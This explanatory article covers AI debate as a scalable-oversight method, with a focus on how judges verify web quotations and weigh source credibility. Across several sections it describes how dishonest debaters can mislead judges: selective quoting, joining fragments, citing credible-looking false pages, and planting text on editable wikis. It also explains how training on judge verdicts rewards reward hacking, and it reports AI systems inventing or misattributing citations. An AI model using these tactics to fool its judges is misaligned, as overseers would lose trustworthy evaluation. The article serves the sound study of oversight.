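# How debate judges assess the credibility of web sources cited by AI debaters

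## What a debate judge has to decide about a web source

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In some recent experiments, the debaters cite real web pages. The judge then has to assess the page as well as the argument, usually without having read the page.

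### How the game works

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

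In the first example, the debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the early statements would have missed a relevant fact. The debaters follow one line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to choosing a holiday.

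The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical question and may be true only in some settings, but they give an example of why it might hold. Two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and marks a small rectangle containing the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed it shows a dog, so he has to explain the green patch differently and says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to tell another, until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to the judge.

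The argument has a mathematical version, in which the judge is replaced by a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the question q. Alone, H can answer only questions it can compute directly (the class P). If a debater can give H some evidence x, the question becomes whether any x makes H(q, x) true, which covers problems whose solutions are easy to check once found (NP). With an opponent, some x must make H(q, x, y) true for every reply y. Each further round adds another layer, and if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. It assumes perfect play and that H gets the last small step right.

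In the original debate design, the debaters choose their own answers, but experimenters usually assign them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. In their interactive version, the judge could also question either side between rounds.

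Researchers who test debate have to make the judge know less than the debaters, which is hard to arrange while people still outperform models at many tasks. Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge, so that the debaters know more than the judge even if they don't think better. Khan and colleagues did this by showing a story only to the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) hid no text and relied on a gap in ability, with a strong model as both debaters and weaker models or non-expert people as judges. A web citation can involve both gaps, because the debater has the page and may also understand the subject better than the judge.

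### Consultancy, and verdicts that become rewards

Researchers test whether having an opponent in a debate helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge questions it before deciding. Khan and colleagues take this baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). They run it once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers they rate highly.

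In a debate, the opponent has a motive to open a cited page and report any passage that weakens the case it was cited for. A consultant has no opponent, so any doubt about the page has to start with the judge.

A judge's mistakes become more serious when its verdict is also the reward for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on mathematics problems. The same model acts as a solver, which writes a solution, and as a critic, which writes a critique of it. A weaker judge model, which stays fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

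A weakness in the judge causes occasional wrong answers when the verdict is only used to answer a question, but when the verdict is the training reward, the model learns to trigger the same mistake repeatedly because training reinforces whatever won. This is called reward hacking, and Carro and colleagues use "judge hacking" for cases where the model exploits the judge's own biases. Kenton and colleagues cap critiques at 150 words or fewer partly for this reason, since a judge that favours length would train the critic to write longer critiques. Similarly, if a judge tends to believe any sentence that cites a university, training will produce debaters that cite universities whether or not the university's page supports the claim.

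### One agreed text, or the open web

In most debate experiments with quotations, the debaters quote one fixed text. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The questions were about what happens in the story, so nothing outside the story could make it false. If the narrator describes the captain lying to his crew, both debaters and the judge accept that he lied.

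A debater can still mislead with such a text by choosing what to show. Irving and colleagues built this into their only machine experiment, in which two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that cannot see the image. Neither player can falsify a pixel, but the dishonest one can pick pixels that make a 4 look like a 9.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), when debaters argue about a story the judge cannot see, some of the benefit of debate may come from the debaters fetching evidence for the judge rather than from the judge checking arguments better. Fetching evidence helps a great deal when the text is always right, but on the web its value depends on how reliable the page is.

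Some questions come with more context than anyone can read, up to the entire internet. Irving and colleagues would let a debater reveal a small part of it, such as a passage from one web page, but they write that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

A pixel meets that condition because it is part of the picture in dispute. A web page about face masks is testimony about them, and whoever wrote it may have been careless, out of date or paid. A program can guarantee that the quoted words are on the page, but not that they are true. A debater can therefore support a false claim by accurately quoting a false page.

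As Michael and colleagues describe the original debate proposal, the judge should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, the best strategy under that rule is never to lie. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule from their own experiments. It would be hard to apply to web sources, because a debater who repeats a page's error might be lying, mistaken or merely quoting.

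The opponent can object to a bad source, but some objections are easier to prove than others. If a debater has cut a sentence off halfway, the other side can quote the rest of it. To show that a page is untrustworthy, the other side usually has to cite another page, and the judge then has to decide whether to trust that one too. The dispute over the cat ended in a single pixel, which the judge could check, but a dispute over a source can end in a website the judge has never heard of. The assumption that the judge gets the last step right is weakest in such cases.

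### Four questions about a citation

A judge who meets a quotation from the web has four things to settle:

1. Are the words on the page?
2. Do they mean what the debater says they mean?
3. Is the source reliable?
4. Does it add anything to the other sources cited?

Some of these questions were separated before debates used web pages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering model that could quote only verbatim from the documents it retrieved, so the quoted words always appeared in the source. Human raters then judged separately whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it. Neither rating shows whether the quoted document is right. Few experiments have tested any of the four questions inside an AI debate, so much of the evidence comes from research on fact-checking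 and on language models given conflicting sources.

These questions can be applied to a claim from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), a study of debates about COVID-19. The claim is that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols, the tiny airborne droplets that carry infection. The study took its claims from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that pairs statements based on news articles with sentences from scientific abstracts. The dataset's annotators created false statements by rewriting true ones. In one example, they changed a statement that cloth masks protect much less than medical masks to say that they protect just as well. A debate over the aerosol claim has the same two positions, with one side defending the claim and the other arguing that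 homemade masks do the job equally well.

The published evidence mostly favours the claim. In *Professional and Home-Made Face Masks Reduce Exposure to Respiratory Infections*, van der Sande, Teunis and Sabel (2008) tested masks on volunteers and found that surgical masks reduced exposure to aerosols more than homemade ones did. The studies in the systematic review *Conservation Practices for Personal Protective Equipment* generally support the claim too, though they differ a good deal from one another. However, another review, *Efficacy and Use of Cloth Masks*, includes an experiment in which homemade masks blocked almost as much of an avian influenza virus as surgical masks did (95.15% against 97.14%). This gives the debater on the weaker side real evidence to build on, as is often the case.

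The following two citations, one from each side, are invented, and so are the organisations. The debater defending the claim cites the infection-control page of Marlow Vale Hospital: "In our tests, homemade cotton masks let through twice as many particles as surgical masks." The debater attacking it cites the Free Breathing Institute: "Homemade masks stopped 95 per cent of airborne virus, much the same as surgical masks."

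To check the words, the judge looks for each sentence on the page it supposedly comes from. The judge checks whether "twice as many" appears on the hospital's page or is the debater's rewording of "more", and whether the page cited for the 95 per cent figure contains it and is really the Institute's. This is close to clerical work, and even when everything matches, the judge has learned very little about masks.

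To check what a quoted sentence means, somebody has to read the text around it. Suppose the Institute's page goes on to explain that the masks had several layers of kitchen paper inside, and that plain cloth did far worse. The quotation is then exact but almost useless against a claim about cloth masks. If the "particles" in the hospital's tests were coarse dust, the result does not apply to aerosols, and the passage gives no reason to believe the claim attached to it, even if it is quoted word for word.

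To assess reliability, the judge has to look beyond the page. The judge needs to know who runs the Free Breathing Institute, whether it sells masks, and whether its earlier statements proved accurate. For the hospital, the judge needs to know whether it tested anything or whether someone in its press office copied a figure from elsewhere. The page itself is poor evidence on these points because the people who wrote it have an interest in the answers.

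Whether a citation adds anything depends on the evidence already in the debate. If the hospital took its figure from a study that the debater has already cited, citing the hospital gives the judge no new evidence. This can easily happen with the real literature on masks. Both *Conservation Practices for Personal Protective Equipment* and *Efficacy and Use of Cloth Masks* describe what appears to be the same experiment with avian influenza virus and homemade masks containing kitchen paper or kitchen towels. A debater who cited both reviews for the near-tie would seem to have two sources but would be relying on one experiment.

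A citation that passes one of these checks can still fail the next. For example, the Institute's sentence could be on the page, mean exactly what the debater says it means, and be new to the debate, but still be false because the Institute makes things up.

### Reliability and credibility

This section distinguishes reliability from credibility, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliability is how often the statements a source publishes are true, regardless of whether any judge looks at it. Credibility is how believable the source appears to the judge, so the same page can be highly credible to one judge and not at all credible to another.

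A source can look more or less reliable than it is. The Free Breathing Institute might have a sober name, a clean layout and a long list of references, and be wrong most of the time. A careful laboratory might publish its results on a page that looks abandoned. Reliability is the rate at which a source's claims are true, so a judge who estimates it correctly can still wrongly accept or reject a particular claim.

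A judge wants to know whether a web source is reliable, but the verdict depends on how credible the source seems, so debaters benefit from citing sources that seem credible. This does no harm when those sources are also reliable, but a debater arguing for the false answer has a strong incentive to find pages that look more reliable than they are. The judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues could not open the sources, yet the model judges had instructions to evaluate the credibility of each side's citations. A judge in that position has only the source's name, the debater's account of it, the opponent's objections, and the judge's own prior knowledge.

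## Checking that the quoted words are on the page

Several debate experiments use a program to check whether quoted words appear in the source and to show the judge the result. This is simple when the experimenters hold a fixed copy of the source text. It is harder with a live web page, because the debater and the program may receive different versions.

### How the quote tool works

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where only the debaters can read the story, the check has four steps:

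1. The debater puts a pair of tags around the words it wants to quote.
2. The program searches the story for those words.
3. If they directly match a portion of the story, the program changes the tags to ones that mean "verified". Otherwise it changes them to ones that mean "unverified".
4. The judge reads the argument with these marks, under an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

Programs that compare texts often normalise them first, removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. Khan and colleagues normalised both the quotation and the story when they counted invented quotations. They called a quotation fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no word sequences with the story. Quotations that a debater gives without using the tags aren't checked, so the judge should treat them as unverified too.

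The tool follows an earlier one that Anthropic described in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The judge there had the same instruction, which also covered text in ordinary quotation marks. Anthropic did not limit how much a debater could quote, although a debater could have passed every check by copying out the whole passage. Debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training, and Anthropic would have penalised a sharp increase.

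Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave both debaters and judges a similar tool, which checks whether a passage is in the article under debate. They based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues wherever possible, so their judges started from much the same assumption, that a passage the tool confirms is safe to treat as part of the article. They used the tool on three sets of questions in which only the debaters had the article. Judges did better with debate than when they had neither help nor the article, but no better than when they could read the article.

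### How much the quotations help

The main results of Khan and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest because their best debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. Human judges who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. A model judge with the full story reached 92.5%, so for model judges, debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between seeing only the question and answers and reading the story.

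Quotations seem to account for a good part of this. Khan and colleagues tested three versions of the debates, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily, and most accurate with quotations alone, by a wide margin over the mixed version. The order was the same in consultancy. The free text that debaters added to their quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still chose the mixed version for their main experiments because people find it more natural to read.

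Sixteen of the 21 human judges filled in a questionnaire partway through the project, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding.

Among the debaters, GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotes. Claude 2.1 used more quotes, but shorter ones, and both it and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more quotes than GPT-4-Turbo did. When Khan and colleagues had a debater write several arguments and kept the most persuasive one, the share of verified quotes tended to rise. This is encouraging for training because it suggests that pressure to persuade this kind of judge also pushes debaters to use real quotes.

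Khan and colleagues report that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite being instructed to trust only verified ones. Removing unmatched quotations before the judge sees them is a stronger safeguard than a mark the judge can ignore, but it would also remove genuine quotations that the program failed to match.

Khan and colleagues also reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, quotations could not easily show the right answer. The researchers traced none of these mistakes to unverified quotes from the honest debater. Once a program checks that quotes match the source, most of the remaining mistakes come from which passages the debaters choose to quote.

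### Whether the marks themselves help

The three-way test compares debates with quotations to debates without them. It doesn't show what would happen if the debaters kept their quotations but the judge couldn't see the marks. The benefit might come from the program's check, or simply from the judge seeing some of the story's own words.

One small student project did make this comparison. *Are LLMs really that gullible?*, posted by AlmightyPeanut on the code-sharing site GitHub, ran debates about the same kind of stories with and without quote verification, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It found no visible change in the outcomes.

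This is very weak evidence that matching makes no difference. If the 200 judgments are independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so matching could have lowered accuracy by almost 10 points or raised it by almost 7.

AlmightyPeanut also found that the judge strongly favoured whichever answer came first. The more the verdict depends on the order of the answers, the less the marks on the quotations can change it. A useful replication would need enough questions to detect a small difference and a judge that clearly benefits from debate.

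Even a correct check may do harm. Marcellino (2026), in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, generated descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Only the debaters could read the descriptions, but the judge could pick a few statements from the debate and ask another model whether the descriptions supported them. This checks claims rather than quotations, but as with a verification mark, the judge learns that a particular statement has passed.

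With no checks, a judge running on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the debaters, sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates. The rate was 8.8% with one check, 9.4% with two, 5.3% with five, and zero with twenty, though Marcellino ran only 39 debates with twenty checks, compared with 318 for each of the other settings. With a weaker judge, the rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

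Marcellino read the debates that the judges got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. The first was that the checking model rejected a true statement. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't mention a dispute, and the checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed". The second was that the judge checked something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater more. The first cause accounted for about 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes, and the second for about 80% of the weaker judge's.

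Both could happen with quotations. A program can fail to find a real quotation, and a debater can collect verified marks on passages irrelevant to the question. But this was a small test on invented worlds, and nobody appears to have run it with marks on quotations.

### Exact matches and joined fragments

Strict matching rejects many honest quotations. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had this problem when building a set of 1,915 legal questions and answers from Canadian federal statutes. They told the model that wrote the answers to copy any quoted passage character for character, without ellipses. It often joined separate pieces anyway, typically the opening words of a provision and the one subparagraph that applied. Lawyers routinely quote this way, but a program looking for one continuous passage would treat the result as made up.

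Xu and colleagues therefore sort quotations into six tiers. To illustrate the tiers, suppose that a page from the Free Breathing Institute, the invented organisation in the mask example, reads: "Homemade masks stopped 95 per cent of airborne virus, much the same as surgical masks. Each mask held four layers of kitchen paper. Masks of cloth alone stopped far less." Suppose also that the saved text has a line break between "airborne" and "virus".

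| Tier | What has to match | What the debater quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character | "Homemade masks stopped 95 per cent of airborne virus", with the line break |
| Normalised | Everything except spacing and the codes for bold or italic type | The same words, with a space in place of the line break |
| Cleaned | As above, but also ignoring quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | The same words, ending in a full stop where the page has a comma |
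| Assembled | Every fragment, though not as one continuous passage | "Homemade masks … of cloth alone … stopped 95 per cent of airborne virus" |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | "Homemade masks stopped 95 per cent of airborne virus … as every hospital accepts" |
| Unsupported | Fewer than half of the fragments | "Homemade masks stopped 96 per cent of airborne virus" |

Xu and colleagues removed questions with quotations in the bottom two tiers and kept the rest. The assembled tier is the risky one for debate, because its definition requires only that each fragment occur somewhere in the statute. In the table, every fragment comes from the page, but together they state the opposite of what the page reports about plain cloth.

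A stricter rule requiring the fragments to appear in their original order would catch this example, but not "Homemade masks stopped … far less", which keeps the order and misrepresents the page just as badly. Joining fragments is fairly safe in a statute, where the opening words of a provision are meant to be read with each subparagraph, but sentences on a web page aren't written to be combined this way.

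A debater who miscopies one digit gets the same "unsupported" result as one who invents a whole sentence. The judge would learn more from seeing the quotation next to the closest passage on the page.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often a small model's quotations matched the statutes it was given. They trained the model on their questions and answers, then gave it 195 new questions with the relevant statutes. Of its 344 quotations, 68.9% matched exactly or differed only in spacing. Including reformatted and joined quotations raised the figure to 80.2%. A strict matcher would therefore have rejected about one in seven of the quotations that a person could trace to the statute.

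When Xu and colleagues withheld the statutes, the same model still quoted fluently, but 83.2% of its quotations had no source in the text. A web debater that cites a page from memory may have a similar problem, so it matters whether the debater had the page open when it wrote the quotation.

### What is harder on live pages

The story in Khan and colleagues' experiment never changes, and debater and program have the same copy. Neither is guaranteed on the web.

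The first difficulty is that a page may change or disappear after the debater reads it. If a hospital edits its page on masks, a program that opens the page an hour later will mark an accurate quotation as unverified. The usual remedy is to save a copy when the debater opens the page, record the time, and match the quotation against that copy. The opponent and the judge should also be able to see the copy.

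Public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can help when nobody saved a copy of the page, but they don't hold every page, and their copy may come from before or after the change that matters.

A saved copy shows that the words were on the page at a certain time, but the publisher may no longer stand by them. The hospital may have since corrected its figure, or a journal may have retracted the article. A program can compare the saved copy with the current page and alert the judge if the quoted passage is gone.

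The copy also has to be saved before a debater could have tampered with the page. Anyone can edit some wiki pages, so a debater with suitable tools could add a sentence to one and then quote it.

Sometimes the address works but the text is missing. Xu and colleagues found and removed documents in their collection whose entire body was a note that the law had been repealed. On the web, a program may receive a login form, a cookie notice or an error message in place of the article. If it searches that text for the quotation and reports no match, the judge will think the debater invented the quotation.

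Paywalls cause the same error when the debater can get past them and the program can't. The program may retrieve only the abstract of a study while the debater quotes from its results.

Many pages load part of their text with scripts after the page opens, or show different text depending on the reader's country or account. A program that downloads only the underlying code can miss words that every visitor sees, and it can also pick up hidden text.

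PDFs, the format of most journal articles, add other problems. A PDF stores the position of letters on a page but often not the reading order, so text extracted from two columns can come out with the lines mixed together. Words split by a hyphen at the end of a line stay split, and the "fi" in "filtration" may come out as a single character that doesn't match the two letters in the debater's quotation. Scanned pages contain no text until another program converts the images, which introduces some errors. Normalising fixes the hyphens and the joined letters, but not the mixed columns.

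An English quotation can never match a page in German. The debater could quote the German words for the program to match and add a translation for the judge, but the match would not show whether the translation is right.

These failures matter more if debaters train on the judge's verdicts. Suppose the program can easily check quotations from press releases and news pages but often fails on PDFs and paywalled articles. Debaters will then learn to get verified marks by citing the press release instead of the study it describes. To avoid this, the program needs a third mark for pages it could not read, so that the judge doesn't mistake them for pages that lack the quoted words.

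### What a match establishes

*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ScamCourt, a debate system that decides whether online videos promote scams. One side argues that the video promotes a scam and the other that it doesn't, and both must cite the video's title, description, transcript or frames. A program marks a quotation as verified only if it is one continuous excerpt from the cited source. Quotations that join separate fragments fail, so a debater has to cite each fragment separately. For a frame, the program checks only that it exists, and the judge has to look at it to see whether the description is right.

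The program searches transcripts that Wang and colleagues made with speech-recognition software, which also translated foreign speech into English. A verified quotation from a translated video matches the software's translation, but may not match what the speaker meant.

According to Wang and colleagues, verification establishes where the quoted words came from and leaves the judge to decide whether they support the conclusion. In the instructions, they tell the judge that a verified mark "does not mean the advocate's interpretation is correct". This is more cautious than telling the judge to trust verified quotes, which the judge could easily take as advice to trust the argument around them.

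In one example, a video offers people a chance at a $50 gift card if they like, subscribe and comment. One side calls this a scam that trades a reward for an action, and the other calls it an ordinary giveaway. All 13 citations in the debate passed the check, including those for the losing side. In another debate, about an investment scheme called BitConnect, all 12 passed. Since every citation passed, the marks gave the judge no reason to prefer either side.

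Wang and colleagues tested ScamCourt with parts removed. Removing the debate at the time of judgment hardly changed accuracy (93.3%, against 93.4% with the debate), but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking videos that the judge wrongly flagged rose from 4.4% to 6.1%. Without any training on debates, that share was 7.6%. They did not test the debate without the marks, so the effect of the marks alone is unknown.

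They did measure how often genuine evidence can mislead a judge. For each test video, they produced arguments for the wrong verdict using real quotations and frames, then counted how often a judge that had been right on its own switched to the wrong verdict. GLM-4.1V, a small model with no special training for the task, switched in 57.6% of cases after reading one misleading argument, but in only 10.5% when it also read the other side's reply. Some larger models were much harder to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each switched less than 1% of the time after a single argument. All of these judges could look at the video evidence themselves, whereas a judge who hasn't opened a cited web page can't check the source directly.

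## Quotations taken out of context or credited to the wrong source

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead the judge, because its meaning often depends on text the debater has left out. A debater can also credit a real quotation to the wrong page, author or organisation. Checking only that the words match misses many of these errors. Most measurements of how common they are come from medical journals and audits of AI research tools, with very little from debates.

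### How an exact quotation can mislead

The table shows five ways this can happen, using invented pages about masks.

| Fault | What the page contains | What the debater quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | "Cotton masks let through twice as many particles as surgical masks once both were wet." | "Cotton masks let through twice as many particles as surgical masks" |
| A view the author reports in order to reject it | "Many people believe that cotton masks work as well as surgical ones. We tested this, and they don't." | "cotton masks work as well as surgical ones" |
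| Another population or date | "Staff in cotton masks caught more colds than staff in surgical masks", from a 2011 trial on a hospital ward | The whole sentence, as evidence about shoppers in 2020 |
| Fragments joined across a gap | "Surgical masks passed every test. Two of the cotton masks failed." | "Surgical masks … failed" |
| A secondary page quoted as if it were the study | A news story: "Researchers found that homemade masks stop 95 per cent of viruses." The study tested masks lined with kitchen paper. | The news story's sentence, introduced as the study's own finding |

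A program that accepts joined fragments would pass all five examples, but they differ in how far a reader has to look to find the problem. The wet masks are in the same sentence as the quoted words, and the author rejects the popular belief right after the quotation, so showing the judge a few surrounding lines would expose both problems. Showing the two original sentences would also expose the joined fragments. For the hospital trial, the reader needs the part of the article that describes who took part and when. The kitchen paper isn't on the news page, so a judge could read the whole page and still be misled.

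In the last two cases, the debater has quoted fairly but the sentence that introduces the quotation contains an error, so checking only the quoted words cannot reveal it.

Editorial brackets can also change a quotation's meaning. The Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context*, a page on a website about faulty reasoning, describes how a writer called Kofahl quoted an author called Reader on human fossils. Reader was saying that no find remains the oldest evidence of human existence for long, because people keep discovering older ones. Kofahl left out the first sentence and inserted "fossil hominids" in brackets, so the remark seemed to apply to all fossils of early humans. People usually take brackets as a sign of careful quoting, and a program that checked the quotation but skipped bracketed words would find everything else in the source.

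Every quotation leaves something out, but the omission matters when the missing text would change how strongly the passage supports the claim.

### When the decisive passage stays hidden

A quotation taken out of context can look complete, so a judge may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* provides some evidence on this from debates between people. Its 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each debate, the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The stories were about 27,700 characters long on average.

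On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters (roughly 40 words) of quotation, which the software highlighted as verbatim. The two debaters could therefore reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in each round. A consultant arguing alone had twice the allowance, to keep the total equal. The judge's screen listed the quotations in story order, which makes it harder for a debater to mislead by rearranging them.

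The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus a small penalty of 0.05 for each extra round of evidence the judge requested.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They did worse in consultancies even though they saw more of the story, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% in debates. Which passages they saw seems to have mattered more than how many. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

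Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each condition. In 52% of the consultancies with wrong verdicts, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the judge had to guess what was missing. An opponent who has read the story doesn't have to guess, but in 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

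Judges also stopped too soon, deciding after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. Each side wrote its opening statement without seeing the other's, so a misleading quotation in an opening went unanswered if the judge stopped there. Requiring a second round would be an easy fix.

The comparison between debate and consultancy and the ScamCourt experiment both give a rough idea of what happens when someone can restore the missing context. In ScamCourt, genuine evidence misled a small model far less often once the model also read the other side's reply. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the missing text, because an opponent adds arguments as well as passages. A cleaner test would show one group of judges a quotation alone and another group the same quotation within its original paragraph, then ask both groups how well it supports the claim.

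Michael and colleagues didn't vary the quotation limit either, so their results don't show how many errors it caused. A tight limit does put the honest debater at a disadvantage when the other side quotes out of context, because ten words can be enough to mislead, and quoting the paragraph that corrects them may take most of a turn's allowance.

In the same study, GPT-4 also debated. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 quoted much less than the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated passages it had already used. The model is several generations old, so its weakness at finding evidence is a poor guide to how current debaters perform.

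### Genuine words, wrong name

The Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* lists misattributions, which credit genuine words to the wrong person, separately from made-up quotations. AI systems produce both, along with links to the wrong document.

*ReportBench* (2025), a test of AI research agents, gives an example of a real finding credited to the wrong people. OpenAI's Deep Research described a method for training models to write database queries and cited a paper that does describe such a method, but it credited the work to "Kulkarni et al." when none of the paper's authors is named Kulkarni.

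In a debate, the name attached to a quotation can determine how much weight the judge gives it, whereas a wrong surname on a technical paper may do little harm. Suppose a debater writes "As the World Health Organization found" and then quotes and links to a page from the fictional Free Breathing Institute. The program finds the words on that page and marks the quotation as verified. Unless it also checks the name in the debater's own sentence, the judge will treat the Institute's figure as the WHO's.

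Pairing a real author with invented work is an older problem. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up, often crediting real authors with titles that don't exist. A debater could similarly attribute an invented sentence to a real virologist. Word matching catches this if the debater presents the sentence as a quotation from a particular page, but not if the debater writes only that the virologist "has long argued" something.

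A wrong link can make a true claim look false. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, one model reported that a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identification number it gave belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. In a debate, a judge who followed that link would probably conclude that the debater had invented the figure, and an honest debater could lose the argument because of a clerical error.

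*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mix-ups. One model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart but paired it with the identification number of a paper on orthodontics.

### How often human authors misrepresent their sources

Error rates in medical journals provide a human baseline. Researchers in this field call any claim with a reference a "quotation", whether or not it repeats the source's words, and count it as wrong if it misrepresents the source. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong.

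About half of the errors were major, meaning the source did not support the claim at all. They made up 8.0% of quotations in the 36 studies that counted them. In one example, an article stated that immediate memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. Minor errors made up another 7.8%, also in 36 studies. A typical one was a reference to "42 patients" when the original described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the 18 studies that looked for them, 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning the cited article was only repeating someone else's result.

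Jergas and Baethge's earlier estimate of the total, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), was much higher, at 25.4% across 28 studies. The difference comes from a change in method, not from authors becoming more careful. When the same researchers applied their newer method to those 28 studies, they got 17.0%.

The difference comes from the denominator. Articles cite each reference 1.56 times on average, and some studies counted errors in every citation but reported only the number of references. Dividing errors by references exaggerates the error rate. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) found about 24 errors per 100 references, but an error rate of 14.5% when dividing by the number of quotations. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of their 46 studies, so their 16.9% rate is approximate.

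The error rate did not change noticeably across quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Articles in more prestigious journals had slightly fewer errors, but the relationship was too weak for a reader to rely on. A debate judge therefore can't be sure that even a respectable journal article describes the studies it cites correctly. When a debater quotes an article's summary of another study, there is a fair chance that the summary is wrong, even if the debater quotes it accurately.

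### How often AI systems do it

Audits of AI citations differ in what they count as an error. Topaz and colleagues repeatedly asked 26 models without web search to supply a missing reference for 69 biomedical passages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems that could search the web. They classed a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, then used another model to check each claim against its cited page.

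| Audit | What it checked | Invented or dead | Does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 24,518 answers, written without web search | 55.4% invented | Not measured |
| Rao and colleagues | 23,269 links, from systems with web search | 3–13% invented, up to 7% more real but dead | Not measured |
| Jeong | 4,863 citations, from agents with biomedical search tools | 0.7% did not lead to a paper | 15.9% of those that did |
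| Onweller and colleagues | Claims in reports on 130 research questions (11 commercial models) | Up to 6% of links failed | 23–61% |

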